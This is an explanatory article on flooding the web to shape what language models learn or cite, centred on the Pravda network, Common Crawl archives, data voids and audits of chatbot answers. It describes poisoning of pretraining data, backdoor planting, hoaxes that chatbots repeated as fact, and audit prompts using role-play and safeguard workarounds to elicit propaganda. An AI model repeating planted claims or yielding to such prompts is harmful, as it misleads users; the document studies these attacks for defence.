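# Deliberate flooding of the web to shape what language models learn

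## How text published on the web reaches a language model's answers

Flooding means that one party publishes many documents in a coordinated way to shape what language models learn or cite. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to follow the words so far. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train these models largely on text from the public web, and the chatbots can also search the web while they answer. Anyone who can publish a web page therefore has some chance of affecting a chatbot's answers, and governments, companies and activists have all tried to do so.

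Text on a web page can reach a language model's answers in two ways. Developers may train a model on the page, or a search system may find the page when a user asks a question and give it to a model that has already been trained.

### The training route

Before a language model can learn from an article posted on a small website in March 2024, a crawler has to fetch it. A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and saves copies. Much of the text in training corpora comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that releases a free archive of web pages roughly every month. Its August 2026 archive contains 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, including 0.7 billion addresses that the crawler had never visited before (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*).

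Even a crawl of that size is a sample, and it favours well-connected sites. According to Common Crawl (2026), its crawler uses harmonic centrality to decide what to fetch. This measure adds up one divided by the distance, in links, between a site and each other site, so a site close to many others scores high. The crawler also returns less and less often to pages that rarely change. It may reach an article on an obscure site late or not at all.

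Developers then turn the archives into a training corpus. Commercial firms disclose little about this step, so the clearest view comes from Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which released its data and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. The developers began with 104 Common Crawl archives, which ran to the end of 2024 and held 252.6 billion documents. They extracted the plain text and removed spam, non-English pages and copies, which left 9.7 billion documents. After further selection by topic and quality, 3.15 billion contributed to the final mix, or about one in eighty of the original documents, though many of those removed were copies of documents that were kept. Web pages supplied 76% of the mix, and most of the rest was academic papers and code.

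In pretraining, the next stage, the training software gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to reduce this error slightly. The Olmo 3 mix held 5.93 trillion tokens. By division, an average web document supplied about 1,400 of them, or about one four-billionth of the total. The March article, if it got this far, very slightly shifts parameters that billions of other documents also shift. People who flood the web are counting on many such shifts in the same direction to add up.

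Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Post-training uses much less data than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that followed an Olmo recipe, used 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 preference pairs for post-training. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

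Those nine days matter for flooding because post-training can weaken what a model learned in pretraining. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one company over a rival in the pretraining data of small models, then fine-tuned the models on clean examples. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the planted preference, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The trend is encouraging for defenders, but it is limited evidence about the systems people use, because the largest model in the experiment had 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial chatbot.

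### The retrieval route

The same article can also reach an answer more directly, through search. A crawler copies it into a search index. When a user asks a related question, the system searches the index and adds the text of matching documents to the prompt, the input from which the model writes its answer. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes this mechanism, usually called retrieval-augmented generation. The service may show a link to the article beside the answer. The model's parameters don't change, and the next user's answer depends on a new search.

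Operators run separate crawlers for the two routes. In its guide for site owners, OpenAI lists GPTBot for training data, OAI-SearchBot for the search index, and ChatGPT-User, which may visit a page when a user asks something. *Bot reference*, from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, lists the same three kinds of crawler for Anthropic. A site owner can use robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, to admit one crawler and turn away another. But if a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, and the owner cannot tell from the visitor log which route a page has taken.

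### How the routes differ

Text published on the web can take months to reach a model's answers through training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's page for developers, gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, the date up to which the company says the model's knowledge runs. The model was released in the European Union four months later, on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of Claude Fable 5's training data at January 2026, so a story that first appeared that summer could only be included in the training data of a later model. These dates are approximate. OpenAI's crawling for GPT-6 Astra continued until about May, and the company collected some of the other training data as late as August. Retrieval has no comparable delay, since a live visit can pick up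 a page that went online the same day.

Text also keeps its influence longer when it reaches a model through training than through retrieval. If the owner of the small website deletes the March article in 2025, the 2024 archives can still contain it, and developers reuse old archives. OpenAI dates the earliest crawled material for GPT-6 Astra to about March 2013. Sadeddine and colleagues describe the same problem with personal information, which a model may repeat after the person has removed it from the web. With retrieval, an article loses its influence once it is gone from the site and the index, unless copies survive elsewhere.

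The source of an answer is far easier to see when a model retrieves web pages to write it. A link lets the user check the source, although Sadeddine and colleagues warn that services sometimes misrepresent their sources or invent them. A model that answers from its parameters alone offers no link, and Sadeddine and colleagues call the user's position a "source barrier". Outside researchers also have trouble tracing sources, because they cannot inspect the training corpus. European Union law was meant to help by making developers publish a summary of their training data. In its *General FAQ* on the rules, the European Commission tells developers to list the top 10% of the domains they scrape, and since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to act against those that publish no summary. That month the AI Accountability Lab, a research group, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public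 summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and that most who listed Common Crawl did not say which version.

The leading companies' summaries fit that description. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, names Common Crawl but otherwise lists only kinds of site, such as technical documentation and document sharing. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the review, is no more specific. Outsiders cannot tell from these summaries whether a given propaganda site was in the data.

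Search results are also easier to correct than a trained model. A search engine operator can drop one page from its index, and OpenAI says that its search results take about 24 hours to reflect a change in a site's robots.txt. Graf and colleagues note that a developer may have to retrain a model from scratch to remove an influence from it. Further post-training is cheaper, but it may only hide the influence without removing it.

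### What an audit of a chatbot can show

Much of the public evidence about flooding comes from audits, in which researchers ask a chatbot a set of questions and count the answers that repeat a false claim. If the chatbot can search the web, researchers can't tell from the count alone whether the claim came from a page the search system had just found, from the model's parameters, or from both.

A model's answers can also draw on its system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions and which users seldom see. The software developer Simon Willison has published a passage about export controls on AI models from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5. The events it describes happened after the model's training data ended, and according to the passage, Claude knows of them "only from this notice". A user who asked about the controls would get an accurate answer and could easily conclude,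 wrongly, that the model had learned it in training.

A correct answer can also mislead, because the model may have based it on reliable articles found by search even if training has left a bias. The bias would show only with search switched off.

Auditors can narrow down the source of a false answer by turning search off, recording which pages the system retrieved, and checking whether the claim first appeared before or after the model's cutoff. Even then, a false answer without search might be a guess or come from unrelated text. Graf and colleagues avoided this problem by training models themselves on controlled amounts of planted text and measuring how far the preference moved. Outsiders cannot do that with a commercial model, so an audit of a chatbot with web search is evidence about the whole service on the day of the test and cannot by itself show what the model learned in training.

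### What counts as flooding

Flooding means publishing many documents, under the direction of one party, to shape what models learn or cite. The documents may appear on any number of sites and under any number of names. There is no agreed number of documents that separates a flood from a large website.

Intent is the hardest of these to establish, and researchers usually infer it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, cites investigations of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The paper describes the network's "apparent primary objective" as flooding training data instead of reaching human readers, an inference based on how the network behaves. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, named this tactic LLM grooming.

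Graf and colleagues modeled their attack on propaganda, because propagandists and data poisoners both need to spread text widely. Propaganda is usually written for human readers, but the attack targets web crawlers, which changes which sites are worth using and what the text should look like. One article can serve both purposes. State censorship is a different case, because it can slant the text models train on without anyone writing for models. *TildeOpen LLM* attributes the one-sidedness of Russian-language web text on certain topics to laws that suppress other views, and a model trained on that text may absorb the slant.

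Flooding is harder to separate from search engine optimization, the craft of getting a page to rank high in search results. Common Crawl describes practitioners who now track their sites' harmonic centrality in the hope of appearing more often in training data, and it sums up the change as a move from "index and rank" to "train and retrieve". They reason that frequent crawling puts more copies of a site into the archives and so gives it more weight in the model. The extra weight is doubtful for pages that stay the same, since Ettinger and colleagues removed repeat captures before training. A company is flooding the web if it places hundreds of articles on other people's sites so that chatbots will recommend its product, but not if it only improves its own website.

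A backdoor attack plants a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. It depends more on secrecy than on the amount of text, while flooding typically aims to change the answers to ordinary questions. Both are forms of data poisoning when they work through training. Graf and colleagues distinguish poisoning meant to make a model repeat certain claims to its users from poisoning meant to make the model itself worse.

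Large amounts of machine-written text also accumulate on the web without coordination or any intent to influence models. Sadeddine and colleagues treat this separately from deliberate poisoning because the danger they see in it is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output repeat its errors and lose less common knowledge.

A flood also resembles a Sybil attack when the party behind it poses as many independent sources. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many false identities to gain influence in a system that counts identities.

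### Four questions for each case

Reports of flooding often slide from the number of articles to a claim about their effect. Four questions keep the steps apart.

1. What did the party publish? Researchers can count pages, date them and trace who runs the sites, all without access to any model.

2. What did a corpus or a search index take in? Anyone can look up a site in Common Crawl's archives, but one crawl is not enough to go by, because the crawler skips pages that it already holds and expects to be unchanged. Presence in an archive also falls short of presence in a corpus, given how much developers discard.

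3. What changed in the answers? As Graf and colleagues stress, inclusion in the training data does not on its own show an effect on the model. It takes a comparison, with and without the planted text or before and after its publication. Whether a changed answer then changes anyone's mind is a separate matter, and an audit of chatbots does not measure it.

4. What did it cost? Cost determines who else could do the same. It also depends on how much gets through: if a fraction *p* of planted pages survives into the corpus, a party that wants *n* pages there has to plant about *n*/*p*.

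## The Pravda network and its unread articles

The best documented case of suspected flooding is the Pravda network, a group of websites aimed at audiences around the world. The sites copy material from Russian state media and pro-Russian channels on the messaging service Telegram, translate it by machine and republish it. Pravda is Russian for "truth", and the network has no link to the Russian news outlets of the same name.

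VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the operation in February 2024 and named it Portal Kombat. The first part of its report, *Portal Kombat* (2024), describes 193 sites. The oldest group, begun in 2013, mostly carried local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the operators added 41 sites for Russian speakers in Ukraine, and in June 2023 they launched five for Western countries, with addresses such as pravda-fr.com. Those five published 152,464 articles in less than three months, none of them original. The translation software left errors, such as a French article that rendered the name of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "The Column".

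The second part of VIGINUM's report traces the sites to TigerWeb, a web development company in Russian-occupied Crimea whose founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, has run news sites since at least 2013. Archived copies of the older sites show the company's logo at the foot of the page. A year later, the Atlantic Council think tank's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) confirmed the connection in *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025). TigerWeb's own website shared a Google advertising code with a set of the early news sites. VIGINUM suspects that TigerWeb works for a client. It noticed technical similarities to Inforos, a group of sites that the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence, but could not establish a direct link or identify the client.

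The network kept growing after it was exposed. Within weeks it had expanded across the European Union, according to the European Digital Media Observatory's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024). In autumn 2024 the operators moved the sites under one domain, news-pravda.com. By early 2025, DFRLab counted 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions, some in Welsh, Basque and Galician. A site for the United States appeared the day before the 2024 presidential election. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and Shevchenko in 2025, but by spring 2026 the network had more than 150 sites and over eighty languages, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026).

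### Output and readership

The usual estimate of the network's output, at least 3.6 million articles a year, comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The researchers found 97 distinct sites, picked ten at random and counted what each published over 48 hours in January or February 2025. They then scaled up the average, 213 articles per site, to the whole network and a full year.

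This is a rough estimate. The Serbian-language site supplied 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample, and without it the same calculation gives about 2 million a year. But the sample missed the US site, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the ten others together. The American Sunlight Project therefore considers its figure too low.

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a report for the ratings company NewsGuard, present the estimate as a count of 3.6 million articles published in 2024. That is probably too high for 2024, because by April 2025 the Finnish company CheckFirst had found only 3.7 million articles going back to summer 2023, according to DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers*. CheckFirst collects the articles from the sites' own data feeds. The estimate is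 closer to the rate for 2025. *Link by link* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, put the total at more than 5.8 million in November. If both counts cover the same sites, the network added 2.1 million articles in seven months, a rate of 3.6 million a year.

Few people visit the network's sites. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each, according to an outside estimate that the American Sunlight Project cites. In two days the following month, the site published more than three times as many articles as it had visits in all of December. By comparison, RT, the Russian state broadcaster, gets over 14.4 million visits a month, according to DW, the German broadcaster. Social media adds little to the network's audience. Of the 67 Telegram channels that the American Sunlight Project found through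 the sites' home pages, half had eight subscribers or fewer.

The figure of about 1,000 visits a month applies to only some of the sites, though, and the US site was less than two months old at the time. The five Western sites that VIGINUM examined had small audiences for news sites, with between 10,700 and 55,000 visits each in November 2023.

### What the network is for

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the sites' most likely audience was automated. The sites had no search function, photos and videos overlapped the text, and home pages sometimes failed to scroll. The operators made little visible effort to win followers, whereas RT runs polished sites and spends heavily to reach people. The Western sites also started in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers presented this conclusion as an inference and allowed for two other possible motives: saturating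 the web so that more people come across the material, and making a claim more believable by showing it to people in several places.

Later accounts were more confident that the network aimed to influence chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that NewsGuard had "confirmed" this aim, and in April 2026 DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* described the network as "almost certainly intended" to shape models' responses. The most quoted testimony is from John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Moscow. Sadeghi and Blachez report that in January 2025 he told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan does not speak for TigerWeb. He built a separate network of 167 sites disguised as local news outlets, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*. Although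 his remark is good evidence that the idea was circulating in Moscow, it is weak evidence of the motive behind the Pravda sites.

The argument from bad design also has a problem, because Shevchenko was producing similar aggregators in bulk long before ChatGPT. VIGINUM found that he registered 25 sites on one day in December 2013, at intervals of less than three minutes. DFRLab found that the old and new sites use the same internal software interface. The Western sites may be clumsy simply because TigerWeb reused a cheap system it already had.

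Search ranking is a simpler explanation for much of what the American Sunlight Project observed, because features that suit a crawler collecting training data suit Google's crawler equally well. TigerWeb sells search engine optimization. VIGINUM found that the French site could rank first on Google for narrow searches about current events, but did not appear among the first results for broad searches such as "France Ukraine".

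The network also gets banned material past European sanctions. Its five most cited sources are the news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti, the news site Lenta, the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT. The European Union has banned the distribution of several of them, but translated copies remain available on other domains. The network can spread a local story in the same way. In February 2026 a small Belgian music and entertainment station, Radio Prima, reported a phone call in which President Zelenskyy supposedly told the Belgian prime minister that the front was "catastrophic". No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call. DFRLab found that twenty Pravda sites carried the story on the same day, in languages from Greek to Portuguese. Laundering explains the choice of material better than it explains the volume, because laundered news also needs readers.

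If TigerWeb is paid for output, it would have a reason to publish a great deal whether or not anyone read it. This is conjecture, because any contracts it has for this work are not public. The closest support is a general remark in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a chatbot study by researchers in Manchester and Bern, that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. The same researchers write in Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* that some of their colleagues see the network as a performance for Western observers.

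One automated system can serve all these purposes at almost no extra cost, so the explanations are largely compatible. Influencing models is a plausible aim, perhaps one added recently to an older operation, but the public evidence does not establish it. The articles could affect a model even if nobody planned it.

### Why an unread page can count

Averaged over a corpus of *N* tokens, the error that pretraining reduces, called the training loss, is

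L = −(1/*N*) Σ log p(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

where p is the model's probability for the *i*-th token, *x*ᵢ, given those before it. The formula has no term for readers. An article that nobody opened has the same weight as an equally long one that a million people read. Developers can include some sources more often than others, but that depends on their opinion of the source and not on its audience.

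Earlier methods of ranking and filtering web pages relied on human attention. PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original search engine, scores a page by the links that point to it and gives more weight to links from pages that score highly themselves. A page that nobody links to ranks low. OpenAI used a similar idea for WebText, the corpus on which it trained GPT-2 in 2019. It collected only pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three, which meant that a few people had seen the post and approved, so an article with no readers would have been left out.

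OpenAI soon needed more text than Reddit's users could select. For GPT-3, released in 2020, 60% of the training mix came from Common Crawl and 22% from WebText2, an enlarged version of WebText, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*. Developers now choose most web pages with filters that examine the text itself, as the Olmo 3 team did. These filters may reject a badly translated article, but they won't reject a fluent one for having few readers. Attention still affects which pages are collected before filtering, because Common Crawl's crawler favours sites that many others link to.

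### DFRLab's search of Common Crawl

For *Pravda in the pipeline*, DFRLab searched Common Crawl for the network's pages. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site is easy to crawl because its robots.txt file points to a sitemap, a list of its pages for crawlers. DFRLab thinks the crawler had also begun to treat the domain as more valuable.

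Part of the jump may come from the network's move to news-pravda.com in autumn 2024, because a search for the new address would not find articles the crawler had saved earlier from pravda-en.com. The archive also missed most of what the site published. The main English site already had 257,800 articles by April 2025, so the 40,000 archived by November were less than a sixth of its output.

DFRLab calls 40,000 pages "paltry" compared with the billions in the archive, but expects them to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. Its report also cites an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model, which is a different task from swaying ordinary answers. The better argument for concern is that the network's share of the text on a narrow subject can be far higher than its share of the whole archive. DFRLab did not measure that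 share or test its expectation that the imbalance is worse in languages with less text online.

To test whether propaganda in the archive had also reached a model's training data, the researchers used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta that anyone can download. A base model has had pretraining but no post-training, so it continues whatever text it receives. The researchers gave it the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest. If a model can continue a long and distinctive passage word for word, that passage was almost certainly in its training data, probably many times.

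The clearest result came from a January 2023 RT article that promoted a false story about American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year, and Llama reproduced it almost word for word when given its first sentence. Llama's training data therefore very probably contained the text, but the test does not show whether it came from RT's own page, a copy elsewhere or a source other than Common Crawl. The test also does not show whether Llama would repeat the claim to someone who asked about the laboratories, since continuing an article is a different task from answering a question.

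Doppelgänger, another long-running Russian influence operation, gave the opposite result. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites, RRN, during 2023, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of them. DFRLab takes this as a sign that a page can be in the archive without entering a model's training data. Meta may have filtered the pages out. Or the model may have trained on them but be unable to reproduce them, because models memorise repeated text far more readily than text that appears only once in their training data. The model's failure to reproduce the pages is therefore weak evidence that the operation had no influence.

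The third case is Glassbridge, Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute Chinese state media through sites that look independent. Many of these sites load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's crawler saves the raw page without running the code, so it archived these pages without their articles. The researchers checked several archived pages and found no article text, and the model could not reproduce any Glassbridge articles. It did reproduce, almost word for word, a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War. Glassbridge sites carry paid press releases as plain text, which a crawler can read. This release also ran on PR Newswire, a commercial distribution service, so the model may have learned it from there.

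None of these tests shows whether any model has learned from Pravda. Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, and DFRLab found no newer base model that was both large enough and open to outsiders. The audit does establish that tens of thousands of Pravda pages are in an archive that many developers use. It is still unknown whether those pages passed any developer's filters or changed a model.

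### Links from Wikipedia and other sites

The network's text can also reach models through pages that people do read. In March 2025, DFRLab and CheckFirst counted 1,907 links to its sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. This could matter because developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training. By DFRLab's figures, Wikipedia made up 3% of GPT-3's training mix, although its 3 billion tokens were only 0.6% of the 499 billion available. If an editor bases a sentence on a Pravda article, a model may learn the claim from Wikipedia without training on the original.

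Most of the links are less alarming than the total suggests. Russian Wikipedia had 922 and Ukrainian Wikipedia 580, while English Wikipedia had 133. Editors most often cited crimea-news.com, the oldest part of the network. Many of the Russian entries were biographies or covered regional politics, so an editor looking for local news could have found the site and cited it in good faith. DFRLab reads the pattern as strategic but does not show who added the links. Andreyeva's *Taming the Machines*, an article on Russian propaganda and AI, credits VIGINUM with documenting "systematic insertion" of links into Wikipedia. VIGINUM's first report gives a single example, in which one user added links to two pravda-fr.com articles to a French page about the Red Sea the day after the page was created.

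DFRLab and CheckFirst found 153 Community Notes on X that mentioned the network's sites. Community Notes are short corrections that users attach to misleading posts. Most of these notes cited Pravda to debunk a claim or point out its Russian origin, so the total is not a count of the network's successes.

Links from other websites are a more substantial route. ISD identified 919 sites outside the network that linked to its articles between July 2024 and July 2025, and reviewed one page from each of the 303 that published in English. Writers treated the Pravda article as a credible source on 81% of those pages, mentioned that it was Russian on another 11%, and explained that it belonged to an influence operation on only 3%. More than three quarters of the sites were blogs and other commentary, but The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes also linked to Pravda as if it were reliable. ISD suggests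 that writers come across the articles while searching for material on Russia and Ukraine, which would fit VIGINUM's finding that the network's sites rank well in narrow searches.

A link can help the network even when the writer is refuting its claims, because search engines tend to treat links as signs of relevance. Common Crawl's harmonic centrality also depends on links, so one link from a well-connected newspaper raises the domain's score and makes the crawler more likely to fetch more of its pages. That could explain why the crawler fetched more of the network's pages in late 2024, but neither ISD nor DFRLab tested whether the links were the cause.

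## Data voids, invented facts and audits of chatbot answers

VIGINUM found that the Pravda network's French site did well on Google only in narrow searches. Such searches often fall into a data void, a subject with so little reliable material that whatever someone has published dominates the results. The term comes from Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies it to searches for which "the available relevant data is limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Researchers disagree about whether data voids, rather than deliberate flooding, explain why chatbots sometimes cite the Pravda sites.

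### How a data void works

Golebiewski and boyd's simplest example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. In February 2018 hardly anyone searched Bing for the name, and the first page of results was mostly pages that weather, property and directory sites generate automatically for every American town. Anyone could have reached that first page by writing some pages containing the name and doing a little search engine optimization. Fewer than 3% of Bing queries led to a second page of results.

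Simple arithmetic shows why such gaps are easy to fill. If *r* reliable pages and *m* planted pages match a search, the planted share is *m*/(*m* + *r*). When *r* is zero, a single planted page makes up all the matches. When *r* is 10,000, a party needs 10,000 planted pages to reach half. This is only a rough guide, because search engines rank pages as well as match them, but it suggests that volume matters most between these extremes, on subjects that a few reliable pages cover.

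Golebiewski and boyd list five types of data void in the 2019 edition of their report. Breaking news creates one when people suddenly search for a name that few had written about. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, manipulators used Twitter and Reddit to link the town's name to the left-wing antifa movement, and within hours had influenced the first page of search results. Manipulators can also create a void by coining a term and writing the pages that a search for it will find. The Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe (2019) gives the example of "crisis actors", a phrase that conspiracy forums coined for the survivors and parents of the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting. The phrase reached national news six years later.

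Outdated terms become data voids because writers stop using them before searchers do. Fragmented concepts arise when manipulators use different words for related ideas to keep them separate, so that people with different politics find different material. Problematic queries are phrases that mostly extremists use. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston in 2015, wrote that a search for "black on white crime" had led him to a white supremacist site. News coverage of the murders later added other material to the search results, and white nationalists moved to a new phrase.

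At the time, search engines never told users that there was too little information on a subject, as boyd recalls in Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024). Their designers built them to return something. Users could still notice that the list of results was short and the sites were poor. A chatbot with web search can turn one of those pages into a fluent paragraph, and the user may never see how little information it was based on.

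### Invented facts

An invented fact is the extreme case, because nobody else has written about it. In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, posted an article on his own little-visited website ranking the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing an imaginary contest in South Dakota, and filled the other places with invented reporters and real ones who had agreed to take part. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact, Germain told Scientific American (*The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*). The article took him 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), which adds that Gemini and Google's AI Overviews repeated the claim but Claude did not.

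A developer can't train and release a model in a day, so the claim must have come through retrieval. It also had no competition, and Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's record of search interest in the subject is a flat line.

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about this kind of manipulation and were working on it. But he had also posted a page about invented traffic police officers who excel at hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's AI Overview still described two of them as real.

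Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to fool a chatbot with an article that named her the winner of a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. He suspects that his claim had gained weight in search by then because some blogs and his own BBC article had repeated it, even though the BBC article called it false. If he is right, the first claim to fill a data void can soon become hard to displace, and debunking that claim can strengthen it. But one failed attempt is weak evidence for these conclusions.

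In the second experiment, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts about it on Medium and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The team made the hoax easy to spot. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", that his university and its city don't exist, and that the papers thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. The methods section states that the whole paper is made up.

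In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. These answers can't have come from the preprint by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), *Bixonimania*, which went online on 6 May. They may have come from the blog posts or the other preprint. Copilot might also have just repeated a user's assumption that the condition was real, though Gemini's blue light explanation would be hard to guess from the name alone.

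Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result to models training on Common Crawl data. Answers that appeared within weeks probably came from search instead. Later answers could have come from either training or search, and she describes no test with search switched off.

Her account shows how a conversation with a chatbot can lead a user into a data void. When she described red eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, which are well covered in medical text. After she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen, they moved on to rarer explanations such as hyperpigmentation. They brought up bixonimania, which almost nobody but her team had written about, only after she had rejected nearly everything else.

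The hoax took much longer to correct than to spread. Three researchers in India cited the preprints as genuine in Cureus, a peer-reviewed medical journal. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, although she offers no before-and-after comparison. Cureus retracted the researchers' paper once the hoax was exposed, according to the political blog Legal Insurrection (2026). Preprints.org withdrew the May 2024 preprint on 10 April 2026, after 23 months. Press coverage of the hoax has since filled the data void with accurate material.

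Both experiments used only a handful of pages, so neither was a flood. They show that a search-based system may repeat a claim that appears on very few pages when no rival source exists. Political falsehoods usually face more competition, but a propagandist can reduce it by inventing the details. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes a story in Russian state media about Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 instructor supposedly killed in a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025. Denmark's military denied that any such instructor existed. Before the story appeared, the only Jepp Hansen to be found online was an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to the United States, so a search for the name found little except the false story. The chatbots of You.com and Meta repeated the story.

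### Two audits of the Pravda network's claims

Two groups tested how often chatbots repeat claims that the Pravda network spreads, and they reached opposite conclusions. NewsGuard's audit, by Sadeghi and Blachez, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, researchers in Manchester and Bern put 13 questions to four chatbots, asking each chatbot every question four times in each city.

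| | Sadeghi and Blachez | *LLMs grooming or data voids?* |
|---|---|---|
| Time of test | before 6 March 2025 | 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok) |
| Prompts | 15 claims in 3 styles | 13 questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported the false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Cited a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

NewsGuard concluded that the network had "infected" Western AI tools. The Manchester and Bern researchers found little evidence of grooming and attributed the Pravda citations to data voids.

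The two audits found similar rates of citation to Pravda, 12% in NewsGuard's and 8% in the later study. Three of the later study's 13 questions were broad ones about claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. None of the 96 answers to those three cited Pravda, and excluding them raises the study's rate to 11%. The difference that needs explaining is in false claims, which NewsGuard found in a third of answers and the later study found in a twentieth.

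The wording of the prompts probably accounts for much of the difference. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways. An "innocent" prompt sought facts, a "leading" prompt assumed the claim was true, and a "malign" prompt tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots explained a ban that never happened. The later study by the Manchester and Bern team used only yes-or-no questions, so it asked whether he had banned it.

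NewsGuard did not publish separate results for the three styles, but a newer test gives an idea of how much they can matter. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) describes how the fact-checking unit of the Armenian news outlet CivilNet tested four chatbots with three similar styles. The chatbots produced propaganda in 7.2% of answers to neutral questions, 4.2% of answers to leading ones, and 53.3% of answers when the prompt told them to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst, and write an article. The average of the three is about 22%, three times the rate for neutral questions.

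If NewsGuard's malign prompts succeeded equally often, they produced about 80 of its 151 false answers. The other 71 would still be 24% of the remaining 300 answers, well above 5%, so the malign prompts can't be the whole explanation. They are also a poor measure of flooding, because a chatbot could follow an instruction to write a pro-Russian column without having encountered any Pravda articles.

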